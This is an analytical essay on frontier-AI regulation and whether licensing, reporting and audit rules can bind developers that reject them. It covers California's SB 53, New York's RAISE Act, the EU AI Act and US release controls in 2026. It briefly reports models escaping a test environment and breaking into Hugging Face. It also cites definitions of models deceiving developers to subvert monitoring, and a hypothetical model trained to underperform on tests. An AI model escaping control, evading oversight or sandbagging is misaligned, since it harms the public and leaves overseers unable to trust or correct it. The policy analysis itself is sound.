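# Can licensing and audit rules for frontier AI bind those who reject them?

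## What the rules require and whom they are meant to bind

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Developers train a general-purpose model on a broad body of data, and people can then use it for many tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Governments have begun to regulate the developers because the same abilities could help someone make a weapon, or allow a model to carry out a cyberattack without human direction. The European Union has applied duties to the providers of such models since August 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027.

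These laws work most easily on companies that already accept their purpose. A developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities anyway loses little by having to publish a summary of the results. It is much less clear how the same law would affect a developer that thinks the danger is invented, or a government that wants to get the strongest model before its rivals do. That depends first on what the law requires and whom it covers.

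### Licensing, reporting and audit

Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until an authority permits it. A reporting rule allows the activity but requires the developer to tell an authority or the public about models, tests, safety plans or incidents. In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans to train a model called Heron. The three tools, in pure form, would require the following of the company.

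| | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The company describes the planned run, applies for a permit and waits | It keeps to the permit's conditions and stops if the authority withdraws the permit | It may need a second permit before release |
| Reporting rule | It notifies the authority of the run, or publishes its safety plan | It reports incidents, such as a theft of the model | It publishes test results with the release and goes on reporting incidents |
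| Audit | It agrees with an outside examiner on a standard and on access | The examiner compares records and security with the safety plan | The examiner repeats or inspects the tests and judges the company's claims |

If the authority does nothing, Heron has to wait under a licensing rule but can go ahead under a reporting rule. An audit produces information, and another rule determines whether a bad result has consequences. Lawmakers can combine these tools, for instance by making a clean audit a condition of the licence.

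When a developer is unwilling to comply, it matters a lot whether the rules require a licence or a report. Training without a licence is a breach from the first day, before the model exists and can hurt anyone. A false report is also a breach, but someone has to check it against the facts to discover the breach, and by then the model may have been in use for months.

### Drawing the line in computation

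A law about the most capable models needs a way to say which models those are. The usual device is a compute threshold: an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies. Say that Heron has 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learns from 5 × 10^13 tokens, which are fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token:

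6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The company can do this calculation before it starts training, whereas Heron's abilities show up only in tests of the finished or half-finished model. Knowing the figure in advance is the main attraction of a compute threshold, and it lets a law cover training that is only planned. California's statute covers a developer that has used "or intends to use" enough computation, according to the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws.

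California sets the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to adjust the model's behaviour. A model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and another 2 × 10^25 in later rounds therefore exceeds the threshold. New York uses the same threshold and counting method.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. In California and New York, a model below the threshold is by definition not a frontier model, whatever its capabilities. In the EU, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore falls under the EU's presumption but outside both American statutes. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*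 (2025) explains that a provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel, according to its *Article 51* page.

Computation is only a proxy for danger. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. This looks like the most important item for binding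 developers who reject the rules, since a threshold that only the developer can check depends on the developer's honesty.

### The statutes in December 2026

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects the model's parameters from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction,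 a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

Before training Heron, the company would not have to file anything about the run. If Heron is its first model of this size, the company does not become a frontier developer until training begins. From then on it needs its framework, and it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. By the day of release, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results and states how far outside evaluators took part. The company may truthfully report that none did, because the statute does not require it to hire any.

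The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of Heron's parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that harms nobody at first need not be reported under that heading. A model deceiving its own developer to subvert monitoring also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

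SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years. The chapter's penalty section, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, names only large frontier developers. It leaves out a start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model past 10^26 FLOP, even though that start-up must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and obey the ban on false statements.

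Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Assembly print of the amending bill, on the New York State Senate website, repeats California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and its requirements for a published framework and a transparency report. The negotiations removed the third-party audit in earlier drafts, as well as the whistleblower protection that California's law has, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

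New York's Act is stricter than California's statute in some respects. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California's statute requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so having its headquarters elsewhere does not exempt a company.

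The RAISE Act does not bind anyone until 1 January 2027, but New York is already preparing to enforce it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open, that DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, will run the program, and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and adds independent audits.

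Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model duties, chiefly of documentation, and Article 55 adds more for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk. As defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it covers significant effects on the EU market through a model's reach, or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Heron, at thirty times the threshold, would fall well within the presumption.

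Heron's provider would then have to evaluate the model. Under *Article 55* it must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including those that stem from the model's development, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. It may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Of the three regimes, this one comes closest to imposing a duty before a training run is complete, because Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. Amendments to the AI Act in 2026 kept this structure; the European Commission's *Article 53* page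 follows the version in force on 27 July 2026 and retains the chapter on general-purpose models.

The American statutes also face the threat of federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but so far no federal law does. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission followed in 2026, but neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses. Pressure can still work without a court ruling.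 In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law, which was broader than SB 53, with a milder one before any court had decided the suits brought against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She may reportedly go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her party, the Democrats, takes control of both houses in January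 2027. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### No general licence to train

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties for general-purpose models include no general licensing requirement for training a model, so none of them requires Heron's developer to get permission before it begins.

New York's statute comes closest to a licence in its wording, but it creates only a registration requirement. Once the Act takes effect, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without keeping a current disclosure statement on file and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and nothing about the model's safety. The Act gives DIGIT no power to reject a complete and truthful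 filing because the model looks dangerous. A developer that ignores the requirement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of whatever else it owes. Advocates still want the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Lau and colleagues list this among the demands that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, made in November 2026.

### Whom the rules have to reach

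SB 53's findings suggest which companies its drafters had in mind. The legislature wrote that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The findings therefore describe developers that report adequately and those that do not, but there are at least two other kinds of actor.

The willing company shares the rule's purpose. It would test Heron for dangerous abilities without a statute, and a statute mainly gives it a common format and some assurance that its competitors must do the same. A second kind of company complies only when it must. It doesn't object to safety itself, but it weighs the cost of complying against the likelihood and size of the penalty for a breach. Most regulation in other industries assumes a company like this.

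A developer that rejects the rule's purpose is harder to influence. Its founders may believe that the catastrophic risks are fantasy, or that letting the state decide who may build powerful models is the greater danger. A fine raises the developer's costs but doesn't change those beliefs. The last group is states with a strategic reason to break the rule, such as a government that sees advanced AI as a military advantage and fears that a rival will develop it first. Domestic statutes do little to bind such states. New York's Act covers only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, and no attorney general can collect a civil penalty from a foreign defence ministry.

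These categories describe motives, and an organisation's motives can change. A willing company may become a grudging one when a competitor pulls ahead. An authority also cannot see motive. A sincere developer and a cynical one can write identical safety frameworks, so a rule has to work for both.

### How an actor fails to comply

An authority can hope to observe only conduct. Conduct can defeat a rule in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

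Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply. For example, a developer avoids California's SB 53 if it ends all training of a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under the law's threshold. Only changing the rule can stop this, because the developer has committed no offence.

Evasion means breaking a rule that applies and hiding the breach, as when a developer uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model and records a lower figure. The rule may be well drafted, but the authority lacks a way to detect the breach.

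Paper compliance means producing the documents a rule requires without doing what they are meant to show. A developer might publish a framework that promises rigorous tests for help with biological weapons, and then run tests too weak to find anything. Both American statutes punish a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, but the developer writes that framework, and weak tests may not violate it if its promises are vague.

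Open refusal means declining to comply without hiding it, as when a company announces that it will not register in New York but continues to serve customers there. The authority doesn't have to investigate to detect the refusal, so enforcement depends entirely on whether it can impose a consequence that matters to the company.

Each motive can take more than one form. A company that complies only when it must will probably favour avoidance and paper compliance, which are cheap and often legal. A developer that rejects the rule may refuse publicly on principle, evade it secretly out of prudence, or stay lawfully below a threshold as long as that barely limits its work. A state can use every form, including writing itself an exemption, which no company can do.

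## When obeying a rule pays by itself

A rule or agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off, even with no higher authority to compel it. The test for each party is whether it does better by keeping the rule than by breaking it, assuming everyone else is keeping it. The comparison includes how others would respond for their own reasons, such as a customer cancelling a contract or a rival no longer keeping its side, but excludes fines and court orders.

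Suppose a rule requires a month of safety tests before a company releases its model, Heron, and the company runs them. Then the authority that enforces the rule closes. If the company stops testing, it had obeyed out of fear of punishment. If it continues, it may simply agree with the rule, so suppose its founders also stop believing that Heron could be dangerous. If the company still tests, perhaps because hospitals will not buy an untested model, the rule is self-enforcing for this company. Most real companies obey for a mixture of these reasons. But a developer that rejects the rule's purpose will obey only if it fears punishment or if obeying serves its own interest.

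### The price of a breach

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. For a company that cares only about profit and is indifferent to risk, his approach gives a simple condition. The company complies when

G ≤ p × S

where G is its gain from the breach, p is the detection probability and S is the sanction.

The maximum penalty is much higher in Europe than in California. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

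How much these sums matter to a leading developer depends on its revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That measure adds a yearly projection of recent usage to the revenue from active subscriptions, which helps explain why it is more than four times the quarterly figure.

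| Revenue measure | Per year | Per day | Time to earn $1 million | 3% of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, third quarter × 4 | $40 billion | $110 million | 13 minutes | $1.2 billion |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of November | $50 billion | $137 million | 11 minutes | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter × 4 | $68 billion | $186 million | 8 minutes | $2.0 billion |

Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could release a model one day early by skipping a required test, and would gain a full day's revenue, $137 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation could not deter it even if detection were certain, because the state would have to prove 137 separate violations to take the gain away. The EU's maximum fine, $1.5 billion for this company, would deter it if the probability of detection exceeded about 9%.

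The 9% does not depend on the company's size. The gain and the fine both grow in proportion to revenue, so revenue cancels out and leaves 1 / (365 × 0.03), or 9.1%. California's maximum penalty is fixed, so it weakens as the company grows. The penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.37 million a day. One maximum penalty is less than a day's revenue for every company that can incur it.

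A day's revenue overstates the gain from releasing a day earlier, because revenue is not profit and customers would keep paying for the older model during the delay. Even so, any gain above 0.7% of a day's revenue would exceed the California penalty. But a company that releases first may win customers who stay for years, in which case a day's revenue understates the gain. I have also assumed that the authority imposes the maximum penalty for a single violation. When a watchdog alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which OpenAI disputes, Fortune (2026) put the company's potential exposure at millions of dollars.

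Fast growth also weakens the European fine. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier. If a company's annual revenue triples, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's, and the detection probability needed to deter a one-day head start rises from 9% to about 27%.

Becker's condition can also take in developers with convictions. Let M stand for the value, in money, that a developer places on keeping the rule for its own sake. It complies when

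G − M ≤ p × S

A sincere developer has a large M and may comply even when p is zero. For a company that cares only about profit, M is zero. A developer that regards state control as wrong has a negative M, because it would pay to avoid submitting. If it would pay $200 million, then in the example above it weighs $337 million against the European fine, and p has to exceed 22% for it to comply. A sanction can therefore still bind a developer that rejects the rule, but it has to be larger or more certain than for an indifferent company. S also has a limit, because no authority can collect more than the company owns.

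### When competitors can retaliate

Two developers can sometimes hold each other to an agreement without any authority. Suppose that Heron's developer and a single rival agree to spend three months testing each new model. If one of them skips the tests, the other finds out and skips them too from then on. Each developer keeps the agreement when

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

C is a developer's yearly profit while both cooperate. T, the temptation, is its profit in the year when it alone breaks the agreement. R is its yearly profit after retaliation, when neither tests. δ (delta) is the value today of a dollar the developer expects next year, so it is lower for a company that is impatient or may not be in business then.

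The condition comes from comparing two streams of profit. Cooperation yields C every year, which is worth C / (1 − δ) in total. A breach yields T once and R every year after that, which is worth T + δR / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as profitable as a breach when C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δR / (1 − δ), which rearranges to the formula.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year while it keeps the agreement (C), $130 million in the year it breaches it (T), and $60 million a year after that (R). Keeping the agreement is then at least as profitable as breaching it if δ, the value the developer places today on a dollar earned next year, is at least 30/70, or about 0.43. A developer that values next year's dollar at 90 cents will keep the agreement, because cooperation is worth $1 billion to it and a breach $670 million.

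This result depends on the contest continuing after the breach. Suppose instead that an untested model has some chance of giving its developer a lead that the rival can never close, and that this lead would be worth $5,000 million at the start of the next year. If the chance is 10%, the breach is worth

130 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 600) = $1,066 million

which is more than the value of cooperation. The break-even chance is about 8%, or one in twelve. Retaliation deters a developer only in the futures where the rival can still retaliate effectively, and a decisive lead removes those futures. A developer doesn't need to be reckless or impatient to break the agreement under these conditions. It only has to believe that the prize is large enough, and several of the leading companies talk about advanced AI as though it were.

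### Barrett's treaties

With more than two parties, free riding becomes a problem even if nobody can win outright. The economist Scott Barrett analyzed this problem for pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Because there is no world government to force countries to join a treaty or stay in it, he counted a treaty as self-enforcing only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

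A small version of the model has ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, including itself, and cutting q units costs that country q²/2. If all countries act alone, each cuts one unit and ends up with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Members of a treaty take each other's benefits into account, so each member cuts three units in a treaty of three, four in a treaty of four, and so on. The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members cut less.

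| Members | A member gets | It would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

The treaty of three is barely stable. A treaty of four is unstable, and a treaty of all ten gives each member the strongest incentive to leave, although it would make everyone more than five times as well off as no treaty. Barrett found more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would add little to what countries would do anyway.

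Safety testing resembles pollution control when it lowers a risk that everyone shares. A developer that stops testing saves the full cost of its tests, bears only part of the added risk, and still benefits from its competitors' caution. The comparison has limits, because testing also protects a company from lawsuits, and pollution treaties don't involve a race that one party might win. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a voluntary agreement with many signatories requires much of them. Members can improve their position if they can withhold something, such as market access, from those who stay outside.

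### What a licence can withhold

Even without fines, a licence requirement can deter violations if companies that operate without a licence lose their customers. This sanction grows with the company, because ten days without sales cost it ten days of revenue. Violations are also easy to detect where the licence covers public release, since a developer cannot sell a model widely in secret. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission a power of this kind, allowing it to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But training is much easier to hide than sales, and a company that uses a model only internally has no customers to lose.

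Suppliers of computing power can extend the rule to training. Most developers rent computation from cloud companies or buy chips from a handful of designers, and a cloud company that risks its own business by serving an unlicensed developer has reason to ask for the licence. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The announcement followed the Megaspeed affair, in which a large Nvidia customer faced allegations of passing restricted chips to China. The same month, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. These suppliers act under pressure from an authority, so the arrangement isn't self-enforcing in the strict sense, but the authority can concentrate on a few suppliers instead of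 every developer. A developer with its own data centres is less exposed to pressure from suppliers.

Customers and insurers may favour some developers over others without being told to. A business that plans its products around a future model wants to know when the model will arrive and whether the government might interrupt it. Corporate technology buyers care more about how a review affects release cycles and vendors' plans than about whether a developer takes part in one, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). These priorities could help a developer with a predictable relationship with the authorities, but they could equally help one that ignores the authorities and releases its models on time.

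An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits has to guess how a court will judge the developer's conduct. Voluntary commitments by some companies can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies that never signed them, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). An insurer might then charge more to cover a developer that skips outside tests its competitors accept. This mechanism is plausible but slow, and a founder with enough money can go without insurance.

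Reports from employees make violations more likely to be detected. SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report wrongdoing, and some employees have strong views on safety. More than 1,000 of them signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer that hires people for their contempt for such rules will have fewer informants. Because California's penalties are small, a higher chance of detection also does little by itself. An employee's report hurts a company mainly through how customers, partners and other authorities respond.

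Rivals and business partners can also report breaches. They often understand the technology better than the authority does. A rival gains directly if the offender loses its market over a breach, so it has a motive to look hard for breaches and also to exaggerate them.

### The incumbents' interest

Established companies may support a rule because it costs them less than it costs their competitors. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

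OpenAI made the request after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed its part in it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company then strengthened its controls, which it says took substantial engineering work and computation and delayed its research at great cost. Once a developer has paid for controls like these, it has a reason to favor a law that makes its competitors pay for them too, whatever it thinks about safety.

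Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added expense could form a regulatory "moat" around established developers. He also thought that models this capable might need the protections. OpenAI had made a similar argument about expense a year earlier in a letter to California's governor: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

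If monitoring costs every developer $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion and 10% from one with $500 million. But developers below $500 million are exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties. When critics claimed in 2025 that the law would entrench the largest companies, Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored it, told Fortune (2025) that their worries about start-ups were "overblown", since training a covered model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Entrenchment is therefore a real concern for mid-sized challengers, but for small developers only if California extends the heaviest duties to them.

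An incumbent can support a rule without profiting from obeying it, since it does best if its competitors comply while it quietly cheats. Its self-interest is still useful, because it wants the rule to bind its competitors and so has reason to watch them.

### The American release controls of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government tested how far it could control model releases without a licensing statute. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, with the help of a classified benchmark. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to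 other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted it as a sign that the administration had little desire to regulate after briefly considering licensing.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to order Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mythos is exceptionally good at exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for the public. To be sure of complying,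 the company shut off both models for all customers.

The government's stated reason was that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level capabilities. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. Amazon sells its own AI models, so it was reporting on a competitor, though nothing in the public record shows that it acted for commercial reasons.

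On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In the same letter, he wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote publicly that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

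OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for the restriction, and that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

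That think tank, which is on the left, regards the framework as voluntary in name only and the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to everyone else. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also sees the framework as licensing in disguise, and as worse than formal licensing because a company can hardly trace or dispute an informal decision. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, warned that the limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and benefit Chinese developers.

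The administration describes the same events as cooperation on national security. It says it responded to a specific weakness in Fable and lifted the controls once Anthropic had worked with it on the risks. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It distrusts this administration partly because of an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons.

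I think the critics are right about the effect, but their claim about the motive goes further than the evidence. The Cato Institute infers that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But the agencies had not yet designed the framework on 12 June, so Anthropic cannot have been refusing to join it. Anthropic also already had an agreement that gave the Commerce Department's AI testing centre early access to its models. The episode was still enough to make a government request hard for OpenAI and others to refuse, because it showed that the government could take a model off the market within a day and that a good relationship might help to avoid or shorten a removal.

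The sanction was also far larger than a fine in California. Bloomberg's figures imply that Anthropic earned about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. If Mythos and Fable accounted for a tenth of that, and customers did not switch to the company's other models, the 18-day suspension cost about $230 million, or 230 maximum penalties under SB 53. The one-tenth share is my assumption, but even a fairly large error in it would not change the order of magnitude.

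Anthropic and OpenAI complied because of what a superior authority had done or might do, even though no statute required a licence to release a model. None of this was therefore self-enforcement as defined at the start of this section. Both companies objected to part of what the government wanted and complied anyway, which is some evidence that control over market access can bind unwilling developers. It isn't strong evidence about developers that reject safety rules outright, because both companies already accepted government testing. The controls also didn't cover training, where a determined developer would have the most to hide.

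The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received. A company that knows the tests can prepare for them while its smaller competitors guess. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or disclose who took part, though Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

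The government has since added a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a review by their boards. Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has no legal penalty, so in Becker's terms S is zero unless the government again uses a power like the export controls.

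A legal duty may follow. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report on the risks of AI. Counted from the announcement, its report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

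## Staying lawfully outside a rule

A company that lawfully avoids a rule risks no fine, so S in Becker's condition is zero however large the maximum penalty is. Raising the maximum can push companies to avoid the rule lawfully, because breaking it in secret instead would risk a larger fine.

Avoidance complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. A developer that gives up a dangerous project because of a law also ends up outside the law's scope, but in that case the law has achieved its purpose.

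Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the legal scholars' term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the EU's AI Act, goes against its intent and makes economic sense. They attribute the motive mainly to cost, citing estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models. That is about five minutes' revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. A frontier developer is more likely to want to avoid delaying a release or disclosing information.

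### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort avoidance into three tiers by how much of the law a company escapes. In the first tier, the company stays outside the law's scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers altered their plants with radiation and chemicals instead. The crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified. Similarly, a frontier developer might run its model outside the EU, where staff would turn the outputs into advice for European clients. It could then argue that only human advice had entered the EU.

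The Act's drafters partly foresaw this, and Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign providers whose systems produce output intended for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. Google made a related argument in an American court, claiming that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to what happened on its remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

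The second tier consists of exemptions. International whaling rules allowed hunting for scientific research, and Japan used the exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. The AI Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer could label a frontier model as research, publish almost nothing about it, and use the results in its products. The Act's exemption for open-source models is less useful at the frontier because it does not cover models with systemic risk.

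In the third tier, a company accepts that the law applies but qualifies for a category with lighter requirements. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, which faced milder environmental requirements than a passenger car. An AI developer could keep a model out of the systemic-risk category by training it on the outputs of a much larger model, using less than 10^25 FLOP.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that these AI examples are largely hypotheses. They found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new, and argued from precedents in other industries. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act and may close some of the routes. One of their examples, a developer training a model to underperform on official tests, also seems misplaced as a case of avoidance. They compare it to Volkswagen's emissions software, but Volkswagen broke the law, and a developer that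 deceived the Commission this way would probably be breaking the law too.

### Four hard cases

Suppose Heron's developer uses Heron only to write its own software and plan its own research. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the company never has to publish a transparency report about Heron. Its safety framework must still cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects this provision to growing concern about systems that evade their controls. The risk summaries that the company sends to the state are exempt from California's public-records law. In the EU, a recital to the AI Act exempts a company's own model from the general-purpose duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

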